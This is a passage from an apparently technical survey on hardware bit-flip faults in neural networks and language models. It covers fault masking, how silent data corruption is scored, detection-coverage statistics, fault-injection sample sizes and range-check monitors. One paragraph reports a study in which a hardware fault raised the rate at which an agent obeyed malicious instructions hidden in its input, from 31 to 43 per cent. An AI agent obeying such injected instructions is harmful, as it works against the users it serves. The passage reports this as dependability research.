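The network's last step partly explains these low figures. A classifier reports only the class with the highest score, and a language model that always takes the highest-scoring token does the same at every step. If the best candidate leads the second by a margin m, an error can swap them only if it changes the difference between their scores by more than m. Smaller errors don't change the label or token.

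Normalisation layers limit errors further upstream. A common kind in language models divides each of a token's n activations by their root mean square (and then multiplies by a learned weight):

yᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

If a fault turns one of 4,096 activations of about 1 into a million, their root mean square becomes 15,625, and the layer divides by it, reducing the faulty value to 64. No value can exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, after this division, however large it was before. But the other 4,095 activations shrink almost to zero, so the layer contains the error but loses most of the information about that token.

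How much this helps depends on how many tokens the fault has reached. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced one bit flip in an activation and one in a weight through a language model. The activation flip spread along one row of the next layer's output, which holds the numbers for one token, and the following normalisation layer masked it. The weight flip corrupted a whole column, which holds one number for every token, and then the entire output of the next layer.

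Normalisation also affects which layers of an image classifier are vulnerable. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, which have normalisation layers, Li and colleagues found that faults in late layers did more harm than faults in early ones. NiN has no normalisation layers, and its SDC probability was roughly the same across its layers.

To measure masking in parts of a language model, Chai and colleagues counted only the runs in which a part's output already differed from the golden run. About 3 to 6 per cent of these errors in attention steps and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which together make up most of a transformer block, went on to corrupt the model's output. For normalisation layers the share was generally under 2 per cent. It was highest, exceeding 18 per cent in one model, for the final layer, which turns activations into scores for each possible token and has no later layer to mask its errors.

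### Faults in GPU instructions

Chai and colleagues used the strictest rule for text, under which a single changed token is an SDC. They injected faults into the registers of a GPU running six small language models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, 21.7 per cent of runs ended in an SDC or a DUE with one fault per run, and 85.6 per cent with eight.

The increase looks dramatic, but it is about what one would expect from faults that act independently. If each has a 21.7 per cent chance of causing an abnormal outcome, the probability that at least one of eight does so is

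1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 0.859

So the averages give no sign that faults make each other worse.

Crashes probably account for most of the 21.7 per cent. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 SDCs. If that total covers all six models, only about 1.1 per cent of the faults silently changed the text. They traced each SDC in the machine code and attributed 89 per cent to wrong numbers, many of them far too large, and the rest to the address errors described earlier.

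They also chose ten bit positions and injected 500 faults into each. The SDC rate peaked at bit 30, the top exponent bit of an FP32 number, at 23.4 per cent in GPT-2 and 24.2 per cent in Llama 3.2. It stayed below 1 per cent in the lower half of the word. Flips in the sign bit, bit 31, caused far fewer SDCs than flips in bit 30. The crash rate had no such peak and was between roughly 10 and 33 per cent at every position. This fits the main cause of crashes, invalid addresses, because flipping almost any bit of an address can make it invalid.

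### Loss of accuracy in language models

Huang and colleagues judged faults by their effect on task accuracy. They ran Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 benchmarks covering reasoning, multilingual tasks, mathematics and programming. For each question, they ran ten trials, each with a single bit flip at a random place in either an activation or a weight, and repeated this for each stage of inference. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three models, for four of the benchmarks.

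| Benchmark | Fault-free accuracy | Fault in | Prefill | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.7% | Activation | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| | | Weight | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 76.3% | Activation | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| | | Weight | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.2% | Activation | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| | | Weight | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
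| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | Activation | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| | | Weight | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

In BoolQ and ARC, where the first token is the answer, an activation fault during that token does the most damage, and later faults do almost none. In mathematics and programming, which need longer answers, weight faults do more harm, but a fault that starts after the first token still lowers the score by a point or less. This is partly because Huang and colleagues chose the later step at random, and it sometimes came after a short answer had already finished.

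They then injected activation faults into one transformer block at a time while the model was producing the first token. Accuracy was stable unless the faults were in the last three or four blocks. For Phi on ARC, it was between 81.3 and 82.2 per cent for faults in the first 29 blocks and about 80.3 per cent for faults in the last three. The difference was small but appeared in all three models. Huang and colleagues attribute it to a self-correcting effect in the earlier blocks, which has little chance to correct errors near the end.

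Differences within the last block were larger. Its MLP expands each token's list of activations, in Phi from 3,072 to 16,384, and then a layer called the down projection compresses it. Faults in the down projection lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points, more than faults anywhere else in the block, while the expanding layer was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues attribute this to expansion diluting errors and compression concentrating them. A simpler possible explanation is that the down projection is the last calculation in the block, so its errors go almost directly into the token scores. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

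Results from other work differ somewhat on which blocks are vulnerable. Chai and colleagues found that the first block of Llama 3.2 3B was by far its weakest, with an error rate close to 30 per cent, and in GPT-2 the weak blocks were near the beginning and in the second half. An engineer who wants to protect only the most sensitive layers should therefore measure each layer's sensitivity on the model they plan to use.

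The two studies do agree about bit positions. Huang and colleagues report that flips in bit 14, the top exponent bit in FP16, reduced Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.8 per cent, while flips in other bits left it between 80.5 and 92.9 per cent. The highest figure is about nine points above the fault-free accuracy of 84 per cent, so either this experiment used a different set of questions or its results are considerably noisy. The drop at bit 14 is large enough to be credible despite this, but the differences among the other bits may not be.

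Accuracy is also a net figure, so it doesn't change if a fault turns one right answer wrong and another wrong answer right. Sun and colleagues saw accuracy rise considerably under activation faults on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, which can happen only if the faults corrected more answers than they made wrong. Faults are also harder to detect from accuracy when the model is weak. The models that Huang and colleagues tested were close to guessing on questions in languages such as Haitian Creole, so faults could not lower their accuracy much.

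### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared

Chai and colleagues found that faults affected 21.7 per cent of runs, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses of at most about five points. The 21.7 per cent includes crashes, which flips in activations and weights hardly ever cause. Without the crashes, about 1 per cent of the faults in registers changed the text, and by that measure they may well be less harmful than the faults Huang and colleagues studied.

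Even these remaining figures measure different things. One is the share of runs in which any token changed. The other is the net loss of correct answers across all questions, including those the model gets wrong even without a fault. A run that words the solution differently but still reaches the right answer counts only toward the first figure.

The studies also chose faults differently. Chai and colleagues sampled registers according to how often the GPU executed each instruction. Huang and colleagues picked a layer at random and assigned equal numbers of faults to each stage of inference, although nearly all the steps in generating a long answer produce later tokens. The studies used different models and ranges of inputs, and Chai and colleagues used only one question or passage from each benchmark when they compared tasks.

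A fair comparison would need to test both kinds of fault in the same model on the same prompts, report crashes separately, and apply both scoring rules to every output from the runs that did not crash.

### When the answer is free text

The choice of rule matters most for free text. Suppose a model writes a function that adds up a list, and in the faulty run it names a variable "total" instead of "result". Under the token rule this is an SDC because the tokens differ, but under the task rule the fault is masked because the function passes all its tests.

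Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how common such cases are. They used vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which can keep one copy of the key-value cache for a system prompt and let every request read it. They flipped one bit of a cached number, either the sign or the top mantissa bit, at 30 random places, and ran the model Qwen3-8B on four tasks. For answers that were correct without the fault, they counted how many changed at all and how many became wrong. These are the results for the mantissa bit on three of the tasks:

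| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions, with reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Programming is about 25 times as vulnerable as trivia under the token rule, but about equally vulnerable under the task rule. Answer length probably explains much of this difference. A page of code or reasoning can be worded differently in many places, whereas a trivia answer is only a few words long, and changing one of them usually changes the meaning. A monitor assessed on the programming task under the token rule would therefore be scored almost entirely on harmless changes.

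One advantage of the token rule is that it catches every harmful change in the text. If every token matches a correct golden run, the answer is correct too. So for a given set of faults, the number of outputs the rule counts as wrong is an upper limit on the number of correct answers that became wrong.

But tokens can also change without any fault. Changing which requests the GPU processed together altered 11 per cent of the programming answers but made none of them wrong. A different grouping changes the rounding, which shifts the scores slightly, enough to swap two tokens that were almost tied. Yamamoto and Matsuura kept the grouping the same in the runs they compared, and those runs gave identical text when there was no flip. An engineer who doesn't do this will count ordinary rounding differences as SDCs.

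Task rules have a different flaw, which is that automatic scoring can reject a correct answer. The expected answer to one trivia question was "Tamar", and the scoring program marked "Tamar River" as wrong. A fault that causes this rewording is an SDC under both the token rule and the automatic task rule, but a human reader would call it masked. When Yamamoto and Matsuura read the trivia answers themselves, the share of changes counted as harmful fell from 59 to 47 per cent.

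Some outputs have no answer key. In the fourth task, the model had to decline requests for medical advice. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, it answered at least one request with the required refusal and then a medical claim. One of the researchers confirmed each such claim by hand, which is feasible for a hundred requests but not for millions of runs.

The harm was also concentrated in certain questions. Yamamoto and Matsuura asked each question 16 times without a fault, with some randomness in token choice. In the trivia task, the questions that the model sometimes got wrong made up 11 per cent of the total and accounted for all the harm. When a model reliably answers a question correctly, it tends to still give the right answer after a fault changes the wording of its response. The harm rate of a campaign therefore depends heavily on how many borderline questions it includes.

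An agent, which calls tools and reacts to their results, may recover from a wrong output. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits of one random weight before each run. In runs where the agent sent a malformed request to a tool, it corrected the request and completed the task about a quarter of the time with two of the models and 3 per cent of the time with the third. No agent recovered after it had started repeating one token endlessly.

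A task rule can also miss harm outside the task. Rubey and colleagues chose a fault because it had once made an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its input, and replayed it across a whole benchmark. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 31 to 43 per cent. The agent completed 58 per cent of its tasks, compared with 56 per cent without the fault, so a campaign that recorded only completed tasks would have classed the fault as masked. On average, random faults hardly changed the success rate of attacks.

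## Detection coverage: what it is and how it is estimated

Once an engineer has chosen a rule for which outputs count as silent data corruption (SDC), detection coverage is a conditional probability:

c = P(flagged | SDC)

The bar means "given that", so c is the probability of an alarm in a run whose output the fault has silently changed.

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) uses a conditional probability of this kind that depends on time. C(t) is the probability that the protection has responded within a time t of the fault. It usually levels off below 100 per cent because some faults never get a response. For a neural network, the t that matters is the time until a person or system acts on the output, so an alarm that comes after the car has braked counts as a miss.

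### Several percentages from one campaign

Suppose an engineer injects 10,000 faults, one per run. Of the runs, 200 end in a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), such as a crash. Another 100 end in silent data corruption (SDC), and the monitor flags 92 of them. In the remaining 9,700, the fault is masked, but the monitor still raises an alarm in 400. Papers report each of the following figures, sometimes under the same name.

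| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection coverage | 92 / 100 | 92% |
| Coverage with DUEs counted as detected | (92 + 200) / (100 + 200) | 97.3% |
| Share of faults detected or masked | (92 + 200 + 9,700) / 10,000 | 99.92% |
| Precision | 92 / (92 + 400) | 18.7% |
| Alarm rate on masked faults | 400 / 9,700 | 4.1% |

In every row, the monitor missed the same eight wrong outputs. The 99.92 per cent has little to do with the monitor. With the monitor switched off, the 200 crashes and 9,700 masked faults would still give a score of 99 per cent. The 97.3 per cent would fall to 66.7 per cent, which would come entirely from crashes, and those can be noticed without a monitor.

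Counting DUEs as detected can still be reasonable when measuring how many harmful faults get past the whole system, depending on what happens after a crash. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, assume that the system can then repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback, so a DUE reduces availability but not safety. They therefore exclude DUEs from both precision and recall, the machine-learning term for coverage.

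Precision is the share of alarms that accompany a wrong output. Geissler and colleagues tested a range check, which raises an alarm when an activation leaves the limits seen in fault-free runs. For activation faults in VGG-16, an image classifier, the check had a recall of 100 per cent, to the number of digits they report, and a precision of 82 per cent. In the other 18 per cent of alarms, an activation had left its limits but the network still chose the right label.

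Whether an alarm on a masked fault is false depends on the monitor's purpose. If the system discards every flagged output, the alarm makes it discard a good one. If the operator wants to find defective chips, the alarm is useful, because a permanent fault that is harmless on one image may cause harm on the next.

Functional safety engineers use a related measure called diagnostic coverage:

DC = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

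Diagnostic coverage is calculated from rates of dangerous failures per hour of operation, so a count of injected faults isn't enough. *Whose Fault Is It*, a paper on fault analysis under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, estimates such rates from randomly chosen pairs of a signal and a clock cycle, with an error margin. Also, not every changed output is dangerous. In a test with traffic-camera images, Geissler and colleagues counted a confusion as critical only if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, such as by taking a pedestrian for background. In the networks with range checks, fewer than 41 per cent of the silent data corruptions (SDCs) from weight faults and fewer than 78 per cent of those from activation faults were critical by that rule. A monitor that is better at catching harmless confusions than critical ones would have a lower diagnostic coverage than its detection coverage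 suggests.

### False alarms on healthy runs

A monitor's precision in a fault-injection campaign is almost useless for predicting its precision in service, because every campaign run contains a fault and hardly any run in service does. For example, if a chip classifies 100 images a second and faults silently change its output at a rate of 10 FIT, or once in 100 million hours, there is one silent data corruption (SDC) in 36 trillion images. A monitor that wrongly flags one healthy image in a billion would then raise about 36,000 false alarms for each SDC, and its precision would be below 0.003 per cent.

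Such a monitor may still be usable. At 100 images a second, one false alarm per billion images is one every 116 days of continuous operation. Nobody will notice if the system responds by classifying the image again, but that rate may be far too high if it responds with an emergency stop on a motorway. Reporting false alarms per hour, together with what the system does about them, is therefore more informative than reporting precision.

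Measuring the false-alarm rate requires many fault-free runs, so fault injection cannot measure it. Geissler and colleagues set their limits from 143,000 training images, then confirmed that their 1,000 fault-free test images raised no alarm. But zero alarms in 1,000 images is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.3 per cent. At that upper limit, a system processing 100 images a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. Images in service are probably also more varied than a test set drawn from the same source as the training data.

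Defective chips are easier to identify because some of them err repeatedly. False alarms should spread across a fleet roughly in proportion to the work each machine does, while alarms from a bad chip all come from one machine. An operator can therefore look for a machine with more alarms than its workload would explain, even if most individual alarms are false.

### Weighting each fault by how often it occurs

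A monitor may catch nearly all faults of one kind and few of another. Its overall coverage then depends on the mixture:

c = Σ wₖcₖ

Here cₖ is the coverage for fault class k, and wₖ is the share of all SDCs that come from that class. The weight is a share of SDCs, not of faults, so it depends both on how often the faults occur and on how often they do harm. If λₖ is the rate at which faults of class k occur and sₖ is the fraction of them that cause an SDC, then

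wₖ = λₖsₖ / Σ λⱼsⱼ

In the NVIDIA accelerator that He and colleagues analysed with FIdelity, 11.3 per cent of the flip-flops held global control signals. Suppose that particles strike all flip-flops equally often, that 90 per cent of upsets in the global control signals cause SDCs, and that only 1 per cent of upsets elsewhere do. The control signals then account for 92 per cent of all SDCs. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of the other SDCs but only 40 per cent of those from control signals has a coverage of

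0.08 × 99% + 0.92 × 40% ≈ 45%

An engineer who injects faults only into weights and activations will never see the control faults and may report 99 per cent.

Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the system's workload at random from what engineers expect in operation, so that the sample has the right mixture without further correction. The workload matters because a monitor's coverage can vary with the input. In practice, engineers seldom sample this way because they can often inject only the faults their tool can reach, so they need to apply the weights afterwards.

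The weight of each result also depends on how long a value stays in memory, because a value that stays longer is more likely to be hit. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) illustrate this with a common shortcut in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*. If a program writes a value to memory in cycle 4 and reads it in cycle 11, a bit flip at any time in between has the same effect. One experiment can therefore stand for all seven cycles, but its result must count seven times. Some studies omit this weighting. For one of the programs that Schirmeier and colleagues tested, the share of faults without harmful effect was 87 per cent with the weights and 54 per cent without them.

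In a neural network, a weight can stay in memory for weeks, while an activation may be gone in microseconds. An engineer who injects equal numbers of weight and activation faults and pools the results assumes that both occur equally often. Measurements from real chips are needed to check whether this or any other weighting is accurate.

### Raising the score by adding harmless faults

Schirmeier and colleagues criticize mainly fault coverage, their term for the share of injected faults that do not cause a failure. They use a tiny program to show how easy fault coverage is to inflate. The 99.92 per cent above is a related measure.

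An example program writes the letters "H" and "i" to memory, reads them back and sends them to the output. It runs for eight clock cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 128 combinations of a bit and a cycle at which a flip could occur. In 48 of them the flip changes the output. The other 80 leave it unchanged, which gives a fault coverage of 62.5 per cent. Adding four instructions that do nothing to the start of the program raises the number of combinations to 192, but still only 48 change the output. Fault coverage rises to 75 per cent although the program is as fragile as before, and adding more idle instructions could bring it arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

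Leaving out faults that no instruction ever reads is not enough to prevent this. Arlat and colleagues did something similar when they set aside "non-significant" runs, in which the injected fault never became an error. Schirmeier and colleagues can still replace the idle instructions with ones that read the two memory locations and discard the result. The new faults are then technically active, and the score returns to 75 per cent.

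The same thing happened with a scheme intended to give real protection. Schirmeier and colleagues had added checksums and duplicate data to test programs of a small operating system, eCos. In one program, SYNC2, fault coverage rose from 87.1 to 98.8 per cent. But the protected version took 32 times as long to run and used almost twice the memory, and the number of harmful combinations of bit and cycle rose nearly sixfold, from about 86 million to 502 million.

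That count is what matters, as a short calculation shows. Let S be the number of combinations, F the number that cause a failure, and g the tiny probability that a given bit flips in a given cycle. Two faults in one short run are so unlikely that one can ignore them, so

P(failure) ≈ P(failure | one fault) × P(one fault) ≈ (F/S) × gS = gF

S cancels out. The protected SYNC2 would fail nearly six times as often as the original, even though its fault coverage suggests a big improvement. Schirmeier and colleagues therefore want engineers to compare programs by their absolute number of failures, F. If a campaign samples n combinations and finds f failures, the estimate of F is S × f/n.

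Detection coverage, defined as P(flagged | SDC), avoids this dilution because it excludes masked faults from both the numerator and the denominator. If the engineer in the earlier example adds 10,000 harmless faults that raise no alarm, the 99.92 per cent figure rises to 99.96 per cent, but coverage stays at 92 per cent. Removing masked faults doesn't change coverage either. Geissler and colleagues saved time in many experiments by injecting only into sign and exponent bits, which made their SDC rates about four times higher. They saw no SDCs from mantissa flips, so leaving those out should not have changed coverage.

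Coverage is the fraction of silent data corruptions (SDCs) that a monitor detects, so it doesn't show whether the monitor has increased their number. A monitor adds circuitry and running time, which give faults more opportunities to occur. Suppose a fleet suffers 100 SDCs in a year. One monitor catches 92 per cent of them and adds none, so 8 go undetected. Another catches 95 per cent but slows the network down so much that 300 SDCs occur, and 15 go undetected. Comparisons between monitors should therefore report undetected SDCs per hour or per inference.

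Schirmeier and colleagues injected bit flips into the main memory of a simple simulated processor, and say only that their findings may extend to caches and registers. The sixfold increase is specific to that program and that scheme. But the cancellation of S follows from arithmetic, so it should hold wherever faults occur in proportion to time and the number of bits.

### How many faults to inject

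Even a small network has far too many possible faults to try them all. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, addressed the question of how many an engineer has to sample. In the notation of Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, the formula is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

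N is the number of possible faults, n is the number to inject, and e is the error margin. The value of t depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 per cent, about 2.58 for 99 per cent). The probability that a fault causes a failure is p. Engineers don't know p in advance, so they usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest n.

When N is large, it has little effect on the result, and n ≈ t²p(1 − p)/e². Ruospo and colleagues applied the formula to two image classifiers, with a 1 per cent margin of error and 99 per cent confidence. ResNet-20 has 17 million possible stuck-at faults in its weights, and the formula gives 16,625 injections. MobileNetV2 has 141 million possible faults, and the formula gives only 14 more injections than for ResNet-20.

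These sample sizes are manageable, but they are for estimating the failure rate, and the margin of error is in percentage points of all injected faults. If 1 per cent of the injected faults cause SDCs, a one-point margin means that the true SDC rate is between zero and 2 per cent.

For detection coverage the position is worse, because a masked fault provides no information about how well the monitor catches SDCs. At an SDC rate of 1 per cent, some 16,600 injections produce about 166 SDCs. If the monitor flags 92 per cent of those, the margin at 99 per cent confidence is

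2.58 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 166) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

A campaign that satisfies the formula for "1 per cent error at 99 per cent confidence" measures coverage to within about five points. In the earlier example of 10,000 injections, the monitor flagged 92 of 100 SDCs, so the exact 95 per cent interval for coverage is 84.8 to 96.5 per cent.

A perfect score also needs an interval. Suppose the monitor catches all 30 SDCs in a campaign. The textbook margin of error is then zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to ask how high the miss rate m could be without making 30 catches in a row implausible. The probability of catching all n is (1 − m)ⁿ, and setting it to 5 per cent gives

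m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30 this is 9.5 per cent. A monitor that misses almost one SDC in ten would still have a one-in-twenty chance of showing no miss in the campaign. For larger n the result is close to 3/n, a rule that quality engineers also use for products. The trade site Process Excellence Network gives the example of 300 items that all pass a test, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent would fail.

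| Coverage to show, at 95% confidence | SDCs needed without a miss | Injections at an SDC rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

If the monitor misses one SDC, the number of SDCs needed rises from 299 to 473. An SDC rate of 1 per cent is also fairly high. The steering networks mentioned earlier have a rate of about 0.1 per cent, so showing 99 per cent coverage for them would take about 300,000 injections, even with no misses.

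Arlat and colleagues had to meet this kind of requirement with physical hardware. They forced pins on the chips of a network card to 0 or 1 and checked whether a system of four computers tolerated the fault. They ran nearly 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or about ten weeks of machine time. The best version of the system failed to tolerate 18 of the 4,019 faults that became errors, giving a coverage of 99.55 per cent with 95 per cent confidence limits of 99.34 and 99.70.

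Reliability depends on the miss rate, which more than doubles from one end of that narrow interval to the other. Arlat and colleagues calculated how many times longer the system would run before failing than a single computer, and their more optimistic model gave 2,000, with limits of 800 and 4,000.

### One weight fault and a thousand images

All these formulas assume independent trials, but engineers usually test each weight fault on many images. For example, in their main experiments, Geissler and colleagues ran 500 configurations of weight faults on 1,000 images each. For activations, they drew a new fault for each of 100,000 images. The weight experiments therefore had five times as many runs as the activation experiments, but only 1/200 as many faults.

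If a flip turns a weight into 10³⁷, the network will probably get most images wrong, and a range check will probably raise an alarm on all of them. Images after the first few therefore add little information. The number of useful faults may also be smaller than the number injected. Geissler and colleagues injected faults into nine bits and found that nearly all silent data corruptions from single weight faults came from flips of one of them, the top exponent bit. One would expect about 56 of 500 single faults to hit that bit, so half a million runs with those 500 faults would contain roughly 56 independent tests of whether a detector detects a harmful weight.

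Counting images rather than faults can drastically change the confidence interval. Suppose ten weight faults each corrupt the output for 1,000 images, and the monitor flags every image for nine of the faults and none for the tenth. An engineer who counts images finds 9,000 of 10,000 SDCs flagged and reports a coverage of 90 per cent, give or take 0.6 points. If the engineer counts faults instead, coverage is still 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 55 to 99.7 per cent because the sample is only ten faults.

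Testing each fault on extra images shows how many inputs it harms, and some faults do damage only on a few. But the engineer should calculate the confidence interval from the variation between faults, for example by repeatedly resampling the faults and keeping each fault's images together.

### Sampling where the failures are

Most randomly chosen faults are harmless, so most injections in a simple random sample provide little information. Stratified sampling divides the possible faults into groups, or strata, samples each group separately and combines the results, weighted by group size. Researchers used it to estimate the coverage of fault-tolerant systems well before they applied it to neural networks. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996), in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, studied it for mechanisms that rarely miss faults, and Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage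 estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, compared ways of calculating confidence limits for the estimate.

Ruospo and colleagues applied stratified sampling to convolutional networks because engineers often use a campaign to find the most vulnerable layer or bit. They argue that the formula of Leveugle and colleagues can't support this, since it assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. This objection is a little stronger than necessary. A fault drawn at random from the whole list has a definite probability of causing a failure, which is the average over the list, and Ruospo and colleagues accept that the formula works for the network as a whole. The practical problem is that single layers receive too few injections, with only 27 of the 16,625 for ResNet-20 falling in the first layer.

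Their remedy is to apply the formula separately to every bit position in every layer, but with p = 0.5 this requires 4.9 million injections for the whole network, or 28 per cent of all possible faults. The first layer, for example, has 432 weights, so each bit position has 864 possible stuck-at faults, and the formula requires injecting 821 of them.

The data-aware version replaces the 0.5 with an estimate for each bit. Ruospo and colleagues calculate how far flipping that bit moves the network's weights on average, accounting for how often the bit is 0 or 1. They scale the result to lie between 0 and 0.5 and use it as p. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit hardly changes a weight, so that bit gets a p near zero and few injections, while the top exponent bit gets as many injections as p = 0.5 requires.

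This reduced the campaign for ResNet-20 to 207,837 injections, 1.2 per cent of the possible faults. To check the estimates, Ruospo and colleagues injected all 17 million faults, which took 37 days. The data-aware estimates had an average error margin of 0.08 percentage points per layer, compared with 1.57 for the simple sample of 16,625. They got similar results for MobileNetV2. The method relies on a guess about which bits are harmless, and if the guess is wrong for some other network, the estimate will be least accurate for the bits wrongly assumed to be harmless.

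Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, refine the strata further by using the value that the fault corrupts. Flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.2 enormous, but it turns 2.5, where that bit is already 1, into practically zero. A stratum of "all flips of the top exponent bit in this layer" mixes these two cases. TreeFI separates them in five steps:

1. It runs the network without faults and records a histogram of the values in each layer. For weights, it reads the values directly from the model.
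2. For each layer and bit, it divides the range of values into intervals within which a flip changes the value by a similar amount. It finds the boundaries with a regression tree, an algorithm that keeps splitting a range wherever the split best separates different outcomes. The trees produced at most about 15 intervals. Each interval k gets a risk score rₖ between 0 and 1, which is higher if flips there produce changes that are large compared with the layer's normal values. None of this requires an injection.
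3. It reads from the histogram what share Wₖ of the values lies in each interval.
4. It distributes the injections in proportion to Wₖ√(rₖ(1 − rₖ)). The square root is largest at rₖ = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so common intervals with an uncertain outcome get the most injections.
5. It injects the faults, measures the failure rate pₖ in each interval and calculates the overall rate for that layer and bit as p = Σ Wₖpₖ.

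The last step corrects for the imbalance deliberately introduced in the fourth. Suppose 99 per cent of values lie in an interval where 0.1 per cent of flips cause failures, and the other 1 per cent lie in an interval where 60 per cent of flips do. The true failure rate is then 0.7 per cent, but averaging the two intervals equally would give 30 per cent.

Bires and colleagues tested TreeFI on ResNet8, which is small enough for an exhaustive campaign of 9.4 million activation faults. TreeFI identified the same bits and layers as the most vulnerable, using 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. The data-aware method needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours. Both methods had average errors within the target of one percentage point, but TreeFI's were smaller in the most vulnerable layers and bits. TreeFI's accuracy seems to come mainly from its reweighting, because applying the same reweighting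 to the data-aware method's results for a vision transformer produced estimates that matched TreeFI's.

The largest reduction was for activation faults in DeiT-Small, another vision transformer, where TreeFI needed 72.1 times fewer injections than the data-aware method. The average reduction for activation faults over five networks was 44.9 times. Ruospo and colleagues designed the data-aware method for weights, so the comparison on weight faults is probably fairer. The average reduction for those faults was 11.2 times. There was no exhaustive campaign for the transformers, so TreeFI could be checked only against the data-aware method, on the few layers where that method could finish.

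An engineer who wants to measure a monitor can use such a campaign, but has to carry the reweighting through to the coverage. If dₖ is the share of injections in interval k that cause an SDC and raise an alarm, the estimate is

c = Σ Wₖdₖ / Σ Wₖpₖ

Suppose a campaign injects 5,000 faults into each of the two intervals from the example above. The common interval produces five SDCs, of which the monitor flags one, and the rare interval produces 3,000, all of which it flags. A plain tally gives a coverage of 3,001 out of 3,005, or 99.9 per cent. The weighted estimate is 88.7 per cent, because the five SDCs from the common interval represent 14 per cent of those that would occur. This estimate is also imprecise, because it depends heavily on those five runs. TreeFI distributes injections to estimate the failure rate precisely, but a campaign to estimate coverage would need more injections in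 the intervals where the monitor is likely to miss SDCs.

Sampling cannot correct an unrealistic list of faults. Bires and colleagues assume independent single-bit flips in FP32 values and say they did not set out to test whether this is realistic. Their intervals show how far the estimate may be from the result of injecting every fault on the list. If a real chip tends to corrupt 16 neighbouring activations at once, that fault is not on the list, and more injections or better strata will not add it to the estimate.

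## Range checks on activations

Many of the most harmful bit flips turn an ordinary number into an enormous one. A range check tests for such numbers by comparing activations with limits recorded in fault-free runs. Because the check doesn't require the correct output, it works on any input without a second copy of the computation.

### Setting the limits and placing the checks

An engineer builds a range check in four steps:

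1. Run the network without faults on representative inputs, and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer.
2. Widen each range by a margin, to allow for inputs that the recording missed. Li and colleagues add 10 per cent at each end.
3. Insert a check after chosen layers.
4. In service, compare every activation at those points with the two limits. If one lies outside, raise an alarm, replace the value, or do both.

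Each layer needs its own limits. In AlexNet, Li and colleagues recorded activations from −692 to 663 in the first layer, but from −5.5 to 15.8 in the last. An activation of 100 is therefore normal in the first layer but a clear sign of an error in the last.

Recording activation ranges for image classifiers doesn't take much data. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, used a fifth of the training images, by which point the recorded maxima had levelled off. The recording took about an hour for VGG-16, the largest of their networks. They added no margin to the recorded maxima.

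Checking ranges only after activation functions such as ReLU is not always enough, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. Suppose the outputs of one ReLU never exceed 10. A max-pooling layer follows, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, then a convolution with many filters, then a second ReLU with a limit of 1,000. A fault turns one pooled value from 2 into 1,026. Every filter simply passes the value on, so all the outputs become 1,026, and the check at the second ReLU can only reduce them to 1,000. Because max pooling selects from its inputs, its outputs can't exceed 10 without a fault. A check there reduces the faulty value to 10 before it spreads. It also catches a faulty value of 900, which the later check would miss.

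Chen and colleagues therefore apply each activation function's limits to any pooling, reshaping or concatenation layer that follows it. Li and colleagues recommend putting detectors after normalisation layers, so that they don't raise alarms about errors that normalisation would mask. The two recommendations suit different purposes, because a method that repairs values should act before the error spreads, while one that only raises alarms can wait a layer.

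### Repairing values without raising an alarm

Chen and colleagues' method, Ranger, is a corrector. It clamps values, replacing any that fall outside the limits with the nearest limit. Clipper, another corrector, replaces out-of-range values with zero. The network then continues with the new value, and no alarm is necessary.

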